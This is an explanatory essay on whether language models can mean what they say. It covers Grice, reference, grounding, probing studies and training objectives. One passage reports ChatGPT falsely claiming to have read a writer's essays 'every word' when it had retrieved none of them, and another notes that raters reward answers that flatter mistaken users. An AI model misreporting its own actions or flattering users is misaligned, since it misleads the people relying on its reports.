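# Could language models come to mean what they say? The missing parts and the proposals for building them

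## What it takes to mean what you say, and how language models are made

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by running such a model repeatedly, adding one piece at a time. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The answer is in good English and appears to be true. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether the chatbot meant it, and some doubt that the words mean anything at all.

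The disagreement mixes a question about the sentence with a question about the system. Sentence meaning is what a sentence says by the conventions of its language, whoever or whatever produced it. Speaker meaning is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) use the Madrid exchange to argue that the chatbot's sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They call meaning "a low bar" and explicitly decline to argue that the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

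When people talk, too, what a sentence means can differ from what the speaker had in mind. Stone and Stojnić imagine a Dr. X, who wants the nurse to give a patient named Mary her medication at six o'clock. He thinks Mary is in Room 9 and his watch shows four, so he points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. If a sentence had meaning only when it matched what the speaker had in mind, the nurse would have received no instruction, and neither the doctor nor the nurse would accept that.

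The example may not fully carry over to chatbots, because Dr. X had an intention, even though he missed his target, and a chatbot may have none. Slips of the tongue extend the point somewhat. A speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "rats", has said something false about rats and would be marked wrong in a quiz, although he never intended that word. He still intended to say something, though, so the argument about chatbots rests mostly on Stone and Stojnić's account of what makes a string of letters a word. On their view, a token of "Spain" is the English word if the process that produced it selected an item whose causal history runs back through other users to the word's coining. A language model makes such a selection, unlike waves that happen to carve "Spain" into the sand. Training separates the model's internal representation of "racket"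 near "tennis" and "serve" from its representation of "racket" near "din" and "banging", and these representations then guide what it produces. The conventions of English give that output its meaning, much as the rules of chess make a chess program's output a move.

Stone and Stojnić frame the wider debate as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful; it is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions; and chatbots have no such intentions. A communicative intention is an intention to change a hearer's mind partly by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, who described language models as "stochastic parrots", deny that the talk is meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots do have such intentions, and count ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić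 deny that output needs intentions behind it to be meaningful.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, still require a speaker's intentions. When a speaker, Sita, says "A bat is stuck in the window", they argue, only her intentions settle whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. On the selection account, the word means whichever "bat" the process selected. This account also has a practical advantage, which is that it lets us call a model's reply false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, and it replied "I am actually reading them—every word", though it had retrieved none of them. That reply can be false only if it says something. Stone and Stojnić therefore have the better argument about whether the sentence has meaning, but whether the system means anything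 by it is a harder question.

### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

The standard account of what it takes for a speaker to mean something comes from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice wanted to explain the kind of meaning that three rings on a bus bell have when they mean that the bus is full. The rings mean this even if the conductor has made a mistake. He distinguished this from what he called natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, which they do only if the patient has measles. The Madrid answer could have natural meaning, since a researcher might read it as a sign of what the chatbot's training text contained, as a doctor reads spots as a sign of measles.

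He built his analysis up from cases. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, because the plan works only if the intention stays hidden. Openness alone is too little as well. Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intends her to believe that John is dead and intends her to see that he intends it, yet the head does all the persuading. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would convince him if he found it lying about. The drawing convinces him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out the resulting analysis in three clauses, which come to this. A speaker means that *p* by an utterance when,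 for some audience, the speaker intends

- (a) the utterance to make the audience believe that *p*;
- (b) the audience to recognise the intention in (a); and
- (c) that recognition to be the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

A clerk in a tourist office who says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" easily satisfies all three clauses. She wants the visitor to believe it, wants him to see that she does, and expects him to believe it because she is telling him. For a chatbot to satisfy clause (a), something in the system must aim at the user's belief rather than at a reply that scores well. Clause (b) requires that it also aim for the user to recognise that first aim. Clause (c) requires that it intend this recognition to give the user a reason for belief. Many users trust a chatbot roughly as they trust an atlas, because it is usually right, and that puts the answer closer to Grice's photograph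 than to his drawing. Clause (c) concerns the speaker's intentions, so users' reasons for trusting a chatbot don't settle whether it satisfies the clause, but they do show how easily an answer can inform someone without any Gricean intentions behind it. Stone and Stojnić doubt that present chatbots have such intentions.

The developers' intentions can stand in for a program's own in the case of a bank's form letter, or an older kind of program that turns the output of a weather simulation into a written forecast, because people designed those systems to put particular information into particular words. They can't stand in for the chatbot's, because nobody at the company that built it chose the sentence about Madrid.

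Failing Grice's test is evidence against speaker meaning but not proof, for two reasons. First, Grice did not require a conscious plan, and said he did not want to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Second, some people plainly mean what they say without meeting clause (a). A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not intend the examiner to acquire that belief, since the examiner already has it. A station announcer may not care whether anybody believes the London train leaves at four. The Madrid exchange resembles both cases, because users often test chatbots with questions they could answer themselves, and a chatbot may be as indifferent to the outcome as the announcer. Grice repaired the examination case by changing the intended effect, so that the student intends the examiner to believe that the student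 believes it. This condition is harder for a chatbot to meet, because it requires an intention about how one's own beliefs will appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether clause (a) can be kept.

### Four requirements

Grice's clauses also leave out sincerity. A liar satisfies all of them, but in everyday English she does not mean what she says. In the everyday sense, meaning what you say combines four things: words that refer, an intention to communicate, sincerity, and answerability for the claim. Theories of meaning differ over which of these matter.

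Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about, such as the relation between "Madrid" and the city. Grounding is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to such things, and it can take quite different forms, from a chain of earlier speakers to a camera. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the options in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Causal theories, which descend from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, require a chain of use leading back to the naming of the thing. Kripke added that each person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as before, and philosophers now disagree about whether a model could refer to things without that intention. Theories of conceptual role put less weight on reference and locate the meaning of a word such as "justice" in its connections with other concepts.

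Grice's theory requires a speaker to have a communicative intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this requirement to the meaning of the sentence itself, so on their view a system without intentions lacks reference as well as every other part of meaning. Ruth Millikan, by contrast, explains words and grammatical forms by their function, which is the effect that explains why people keep using them. She thinks the function of the indicative mood is to produce true beliefs. A hearer can come to believe what you state without representing your intention, so on her account most communication happens without Gricean intentions.

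Sincerity means saying only what one believes. Grice made it part of his theory of conversation, in which a cooperative speaker says only what she believes or has evidence for, but not part of his definition of meaning. A true statement can be insincere, as when someone who is convinced that Barcelona is the capital of Spain says "Madrid" in order to mislead. A chatbot can be sincere or insincere only if something inside it plays the role of a belief. Millière and Buckner give the usual conditions for an internal state to represent something, which are that it carries information about the thing, that the system uses that information, and that the state can be wrong, though belief may well require more.

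To assert something is to put it forward as true and vouch for it, which makes the speaker answerable for it. Someone who asserts that Madrid is the capital takes on a commitment to defend the claim or withdraw it. Robert Brandom bases meaning itself on social norms of this kind. In his view, the content of a sentence lies in what follows from it and what it excludes, within a practice that has rules. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes sensitivity to such norms from responsibility under them. Leighton argues that language models track and adapt to linguistic norms very well but entirely lack the capacity to take responsibility for a commitment. Mistaking their sensitivity for responsibility would let developers and deployers escape blame for harm their systems do.

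Leighton also argues that whether a model's outputs have content about the world depends on the framework one adopts. Some frameworks require only that people take up and use the outputs, while others also require intentions, causal links or functions. If Leighton is right, no experiment can settle by itself whether a chatbot means what it says. Experiments can still establish whether a model has the property a given theory requires, and whether it does depends on how people build it.

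### What each stage of training rewards

Companies seldom publish the full recipes for their models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the full recipes for six models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, training maximises

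L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where U is the text, uᵢ its i-th token, k the number of preceding tokens the model receives, and Θ the parameters. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Spain is Madrid". If the model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.5 at that point, the token adds about −0.69 to the sum; at 0.99 it adds about −0.01. Training adjusts Θ to push that number towards zero. A body of text that said "Barcelona" would push up "Barcelona" in exactly the same way. Spain affects the score only through what the text says about it, and no reader's belief affects it at all.

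The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of selected material under the same objective. Roughly 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, so the link between the model's use of "Madrid" and human speakers runs partly through other machines.

Images can be added to the same kind of training. For a document-reading model, the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a loss built from log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I, c), where π is the model's probability, I is an image, c is an instruction and y is the target text. The model now uses the image to predict the text, but the loss still measures agreement with a text that somebody supplied.

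Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model's behaviour with examples, ratings or checked results. With examples, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The score depends on how closely the model matches the responses, so training can reward it for saying false things about itself. The K2 Team used other models to generate demonstrations and found that many of those models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. Even if such a sentence was true of the model that first produced it, it would be false when the new model repeated it, so the team screens these examples out.

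Training on human ratings has two steps. First, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to raise a score called the reward, which here is the reward model's estimate of human approval. (Many developers now have a stronger model supply the preferences.) Raters tend to prefer true responses when they know the answer, as they do for Madrid, but less reliably when they don't. Stone and Stojnić cite findings that non-expert raters often prefer a response that convincingly supports a mistaken user.

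*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains that for mathematics, code and other work with checkable results, an automatic verifier replaces the reward model and scores each response against a known criterion. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model this way. Each copy acted in a setting such as a search engine, a sandbox or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the copies into one model and trained it on another round of demonstrations. Of all the scores, a verifier's comes closest to rewarding truth, but a verifier that checks for the answer "Madrid" gives a lucky guess the same full score as an answer the model looked up.

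Since OpenAI's o1, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates to December 2024, developers have also trained models to write out reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner caution against reading this text as the thought behind the answer. They cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can have little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on nonsensical steps.

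A language model uses tools through a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs searches or programs for it, keeps records and calls the model again. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as the model plus this harness. A chatbot with a search tool can consult a page about Spain before it answers, which gives it a source that the model alone lacks. The harness also makes "the chatbot" ambiguous, since an intention or a commitment might belong to the whole system and not to any part of it.

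None of these scores measures whether the model means what it says, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it can't. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the "redescription fallacy": inferring from the fact that developers pretrain a model to predict tokens that predicting tokens is all it does. Later training optimises for other things, and a learning objective doesn't fully describe what the learner acquires. Some of their evidence comes from grammar. Nobody had scored language models on finding the subject of a sentence, yet given "The keys to the cabinet", they give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about number from a model's internal activity, it got worse at making verbs agree. Grammar is very different from communicative intention, and the finding shows only that researchers need to check case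 by case which abilities a model acquires when it is trained on a given score.

### What would make today's models a stepping stone

If engineers one day build a system that meets all four requirements, today's language models would count as a stepping stone to it in either of two cases. The later system might extend the same design, with engineers keeping the network and adding training, inputs or memory. Infinity-Parser2, for example, was built from an existing model that handled images and text. Or the later system might contain a language model as a component. A separate module might select what to tell the user, while the language model puts it into words.

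If today's chatbots contributed only lessons, tools and data to a new kind of system, they would have helped to build it but would not be a stepping stone to it. The K2 Team, for example, used text from two other language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in preparing the training data for K2-Horizon, but neither model is part of K2-Horizon. A new kind of system could likewise learn to talk from text that chatbots had produced and keep nothing else of them.

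Whether a language model is extended or made one component of a larger system affects what one could say about it afterwards. An extended model is the same network that now outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", changed so that it would mean the sentence. With a separate module, the whole system might mean the sentence while the language model inside it did no more than it does today.

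## Whether words learned from text refer to things in the world

In pretraining, a language model learns about Spain only from text. Whether its word "Madrid" can then refer to the city is a new version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, and not only the meanings its users read into them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), writing about an older kind of AI in which programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains characters only with other characters, so the learner never reaches the things they refer to. Someone who already speaks another language might decode the dictionary, as scholars deciphered ancient scripts, but someone with no first language could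 not even start.

Harnad's answer was to connect some symbols to the senses. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and can then pick out a zebra at first sight. Text can therefore teach most of a vocabulary, but only to a learner who has already connected some words to the senses, which a model that learns only from text never does.

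### The case against reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with them, the octopus can't build anything, because it has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" stands for. A reply such as "Great job!" may still satisfy A, who will supply the meaning. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make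 a weapon out of them, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

This story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice, so the prediction has failed for language models. People have written enough about bears and sticks for a text predictor to produce a useful reply. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on how good the replies are. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, and text contains only the expressions. But readers who don't accept this definition have little reason to accept the conclusion, and theories of reference offer several alternatives to the definition.

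Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the link between meaning and intention with a variant of the case of Sita and the bat. Here she believes that a flying mammal is stuck in the window, while everyone around her can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that she has said something false, so her intention settles what "bat" refers to even when every listener interprets it differently. They argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canadian English and may concern a car in British English. The speaker needn't think about any of this, because an implicit intention is enough. Sita has one if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept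 of the equipment, explains why she said "bat".

They give several reasons why language models lack even implicit intentions. The software that splits text into tokens goes by frequency, so the tokens need not be units of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about correlations between tokens.

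These reasons are weaker than the case of Sita. The point about vectors holds where text enters the network, but later layers adjust each vector to the words around it, which is how a model separates the two senses of "racket". The point about training is the redescription fallacy again. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention by its causal role, so a model would come some way towards having one if a distinct representation of the animal explained the output "bat". They would reply that this representation must itself be about bats, which leaves the question of what could connect it to bats.

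### Names that reach back to their bearers

On causal theories of reference, a speaker's word can refer to something because of how other speakers have used it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply such a theory to language models. In one of their examples, retold by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats the claim to her maths teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. Her word refers to him because she got it from people who used it to refer to him. A language model also gets "Peano" from such people. Mandelkern and Linzen write that its inputs are "forms with particular histories of meaningful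 use". The same applies to the octopus, whose signals come from people who have handled coconuts.

On Kripke's version of the theory, though, Lucy must also intend to use the name for the same man. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention can be no more than a general one to belong to a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that language models can have this intention, but they see none that models can't.

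In *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch tries to explain reference without requiring an intention from the speaker. He argues that reference needs some mechanism that keeps a name attached to its bearer as the name passes from user to user. On his account, an intention does this in people and the design does it in language models, because developers build these models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training texts do.

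Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to the phrase "just the same way". Language models learn words from their statistical distribution, which doesn't appear to be how people learn them. They also use words differently. A person who calls a beach ball red may be describing what she sees, which a text-only model can't do. These differences don't obviously break the chain. A blind person can refer to the colour red, and Koch's argument requires only that a name still refer to the same thing, even if its use differs in other ways.

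Green's other objection is more serious. Koch discusses a demanding condition, that the speaker must explicitly intend to follow earlier use, and a lax one, that she must not intend to depart from it. Green points out that he overlooks a condition in between, that she must intend to follow earlier use but may do so implicitly. If someone told us that she had no intention of referring to anyone when she said "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him, yet she meets the lax condition. Koch does require more than the lax condition, namely his mechanism of continuity. But he still has to show that a training process can replace an implicit intention, and the similarity between the model's usage and ours doesn't show that.

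Green reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a Swahili noun and "anabweka" a verb can perform one by uttering "Mbwa anabweka". The sentence still means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so their words keep their ordinary reference too. Green's argument applies to every kind of word, whereas Koch's covers only names and terms for kinds of things. It also shows how little it takes for a word to refer, since the person uttering the Swahili sentence doesn't know she is talking about dogs.

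*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a different objection to Koch, arguing that training breaks the chain because it uses sentences only as data about word sequences. A researcher might likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what the books claim. The essay traces reference to the designers' intentions instead. For example, if a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, an automatic message from their bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them even though no employee had him in mind. But the bank's program copies the name from a form that a customer filled in, whereas nobody at OpenAI entered the name "Madrid" for ChatGPT to copy. That leaves only the designers' general aim of building something that gives true answers to determine what "Madrid" refers to. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it processes text,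 which is weak evidence because ChatGPT produces such accounts from published descriptions and not by inspecting itself.

### What the relations among words can fix

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question whether meaning needs reference. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they instead explain meaning through a word's conceptual role, its connections with other concepts. The clearest case is "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers either one from "A and B", seems to know all there is to know about the word. A language model can learn that pattern from text, along with the far larger pattern that links "Madrid" to "Spain", "capital" and "Prado".

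Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and", with its output on exactly when both inputs are on, without meaning anything by it. Following the pattern amounts to meaning "and" only if the items being joined are already claims that can be true or false. The problem is worse for "Madrid", because many different sets of things can be related in the same pattern.

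A theorem makes the limits precise. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues suppose that each expression *e* of a language has a value ⟦*e* | κ⟧ in a context κ, which is the text around it. The learner never observes a value. It can only ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The answers stand in for the assertions found in text, such as a line of computer code asserting that two quantities are equal. This assumption is generous to the learner, since real text leaves most such questions unanswered and contains falsehoods. The learner must then turn each expression into a finite representation μ(*e*), after which a fixed procedure δ, which can ask no more questions, has to get every comparison right:

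⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′), κ) answers "same".

If each expression keeps the same value in every context, the learner can always succeed. It lists all expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, and represents each one by the first on the list that has the same value. In arithmetic, it represents "2+2", "1+3" and "4" by "4", so it can compare two expressions just by checking whether their representatives match.

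If values can change with context, there are families of languages for which no learner succeeds. Suppose the expression "*n* is below the limit" occurs in contexts that set the number *n*. Some languages in the family have a specific limit that isn't given in the text, and one has no limit, so the expression is always true. A learner has to settle on a representation after finitely many questions. Say it has tried values of *n* up to 1,000, and the expression was true each time. Those answers fit both the language with no limit and the language with a limit of 5,000. The learner produces the same representation for both, so δ gives the same result for both at *n* = 6,000, which is wrong for one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because some language in the family has a limit higher than any number the learner has tried.

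The impossibility result concerns the worst case and matters less in practice than it may seem, because a useful model can make occasional mistakes. The positive half of the theorem is more revealing about reference. Even a completely successful learner knows only which expressions have the same value, never what that value is. If "4" and "2+2" both stood for Paris, "5" and "2+3" both for Rome, and so on through the numbers, every question about whether two expressions have the same value would get the same answer as before.

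Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar argument against language models. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If English* text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would learn exactly the same weights. This is a serious problem for theories on which the relations among words fix reference on their own, but not for causal theories. Hilary Putnam argued that two people could be alike on the inside and still refer to different liquids by "water", because they live among different liquids. By the same reasoning, a model trained on English* would refer to whatever the speakers of English* talk about.

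It may not take much to tie such a pattern to the right things. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a handful of colour words with the numerical code for each colour, then asked for the codes of other colours. They also showed the models what "left" meant on a small grid and tested them on "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 handled several words whose codes it had not been given. The codes and grids were themselves text, so the experiment did not connect the model to any colour. But it suggests that a text-trained model already has enough of the structure for a few connections to establish many more.

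### Grounding through selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer the most developed argument that the internal states of language models are about things in the world. They posted a first version in April 2023, and the final one, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), appeared in February 2026. The title updates Harnad's. A language model works on vectors where older programs worked on symbols, and the problem is whether those vectors are about anything outside language. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

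- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations from the senses or of movement, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they understand "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

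They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because each of the other kinds of grounding links one representation to another without explaining how any of them refers to anything in the world. This applies to Harnad's own proposal, since an image of a dog inside a system needs something to make it an image of a dog just as much as the word does.

They set two conditions for referential grounding, taken from theories that explain content by biological function. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, even if only through a long chain of causes, and it must have the function of carrying that information. Functions come from selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A state can fail to perform its function, which is how these theories account for error.

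They argue that text meets the condition about information because people who live among dogs and cities wrote it. Most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium. For selection, they rely mainly on post-training. If judges compare pairs of answers solely on whether they are true, and prefer "Madrid" to "Barcelona" as the capital of Spain, then internal states that carry information about which city is the capital survive training because of that information. Those states thereby acquire the function of carrying it, and if the model later outputs "Barcelona", they have misrepresented Spain. More tentatively, they argue that pretraining alone can give states such functions in narrow domains, since keeping track of the situation behind a text is often the most efficient way to predict the text.

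The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a comparatively marginal procedure, added at the end, determined whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and ability are separate, since simple animals have states that represent their surroundings and an impressive machine might have none.

Cojocariu's reply, *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), concerns the selection itself. Cojocariu points out that theories of this kind became credible through their application to animals. A frog whose visual system fires at shadows goes hungry, so flies themselves shaped the frog's detector. A language model is rewarded for adequate language and depends on human raters for its link to the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model only borrows its grounding, and that real grounding requires an organism that encountered things and cared about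 them before it had any words. Requiring experience is a substantial philosophical commitment that Coelho Mollo and Millière have no reason to share. Borrowed grounding doesn't by itself rule out reference either, as the uranium example shows, although Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on other people is a major difference from the biological case.

But real raters cause a problem that the toy example hides, because they reward what they believe or find convincing, which is not always true. A state that tracked what raters approve of would survive training at least as well as one that tracked Spain, and better wherever the two diverge. So the selection history doesn't settle whether the state's function is to carry information about Spain or about approval. Checking results helps in some areas, since whether a program runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a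 checker for the capital of Spain compares the model's answer with one that somebody wrote down, so it still relies on that person being right.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, broadly accepts the argument but finds its account of reference too simple. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation, not by finding a link between the word and the city. Rhee argues that training turns the traces of such abilities in human text into numerical relations spread across the network, which the context then activates selectively. This partly answers the problem of the two bats by describing how a model can select one candidate, but it doesn't explain what connects any of the candidates to the world. For that, Rhee still relies on human practice and calls the model's reference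 derivative.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't meant as evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say a system could have such grounding without having a mind or understanding language. It would still supply one of the four things needed to mean what you say, but the other three would be missing.

### Looking for the world inside text-only models

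Researchers look for such states with probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) used related methods to compare three text-only models' activity for colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Words for similar colours produced similar activity. The match was modest but statistically significant, and better for warm colours than for cool ones, partly because of differences in how people use the words.

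In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of places and historical events into existing models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. A linear probe could use the activity each name produced to estimate where the place was or when the event happened, including for names left out of the probe's training. The activity was also ordered along particular directions, with an event from the middle of a period lying between earlier and later ones.

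Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why a structural match with the world isn't enough for representation. Matching structures are extremely common, and some matches are coincidences. A map in a rat's brain represents a maze because the rat uses the match to find its way, and succeeds because the match is good. A match with the world may also be a by-product of a match with something else. People write about violet and purple in similar sentences because the colours look alike, so a model that tracked only the similarity of the sentences would also match the colours, but the sentences would fully explain its success. Williams considers it a serious possibility that text-only models use such matches in the right way, but their tasks involve only text, so it is hard to show that the world rather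 than the wording explains their success.

The best evidence that networks use what they encode comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT-style network on records of games, with each move as one token. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, but probes could read the state of the board from its activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that the network encodes each square as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. When they switched a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network uses the encoding to predict moves, and its predictions succeed because the encoding is accurate.

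It is less clear how far this carries over to Madrid. The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so the network can work out the position from them. No amount of text determines where Madrid is in that way. Most of the Othello games were also generated by a computer, without any physical board. In addition, a network can predict accurately with a poor map. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. It nearly always predicted a legal next turn, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs contained streets that don't exist, and its performance dropped when they forced detours.

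Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, add the rule that if the tester supplies the step that turns internal activity into a meaning, that step belongs to the measuring instrument and not to the system. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probe on latitude and longitude, so the map it produced shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it as a map. Nanda's interventions provide stronger evidence because they work through the network's own later steps. Quigley and Maynard also examined a toy agent and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both, they found evidence that a particular mechanism contributes to present performance, but they could not establish that training had retained it because of that contribution, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition requires.

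On their theory, no probe could establish reference by itself. They consider an untrained network that happens by chance to have the same parameters as a trained one. It would produce the same answers, and every probe and intervention would give the same result. They hold that its states would still refer to nothing, because it has no history. If they are right, we have to study how training shaped a state as well as what the state does now. Someone who finds their conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that reference depends on history, and that doubt applies equally to the chains that connect Lucy to Peano.

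The evidence is strongest for the modest conclusion that a language model's words refer as English words do, which requires no new design. The case that a model's internal states are themselves about the world is good in an enclosed domain such as Othello, but unproven for most of what chatbots discuss. Settling that question would not tell us how well a model keeps up with the things it refers to. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a calibrated laboratory test, whose standards and later checks can expose an error, and a text-only model that produces the figure because such figures fit that kind of document. The sentence has the same content in both cases, but only the laboratory has a way to find out that it is wrong. Similarly, if Spain moved its capital to Seville tomorrow, a text-only model's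 "Madrid" would still refer to Madrid, but the model would keep producing "Madrid is the capital of Spain" until somebody retrained it or gave it newer text.

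## Adding sight, hearing and action to a language model

Connecting an existing language model to a camera, a microphone or a robot arm is one way to make it less dependent on new text. The system could then check some of its statements against something other than writing. It is harder to establish whether its words would also mean more to it.

### How a picture becomes vectors

A language model computes with one vector per token, so engineers have to turn a picture into vectors of the same length. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) describes a common design. Software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture 224 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square, gives 256 patches, each with 588 colour values. A second network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors that reflect what each patch shows and what surrounds it. A small connecting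 network converts these to the length of the token vectors, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the user's question. Developers then train the combined system to answer questions about pictures. Sound can enter in much the same way, with short slices of a recording in place of patches.

The vision encoder needs training of its own. One method, which OpenAI's CLIP model made popular in 2021, uses pictures with captions. One encoder turns each picture into a single vector, another does the same for each caption, and both vectors are scaled to length 1. Multiplying two such vectors number by number and adding up the results gives their similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of N pairs, the contrastive loss is

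L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(pᵢ·cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(pᵢ·cⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(pᵢ·cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ·cᵢ/τ) ) ]

where pᵢ and cᵢ are the vectors of the i-th picture and its caption. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The first term measures how well a picture singles out its own caption from all those in the batch, and the second how well a caption singles out its own picture.

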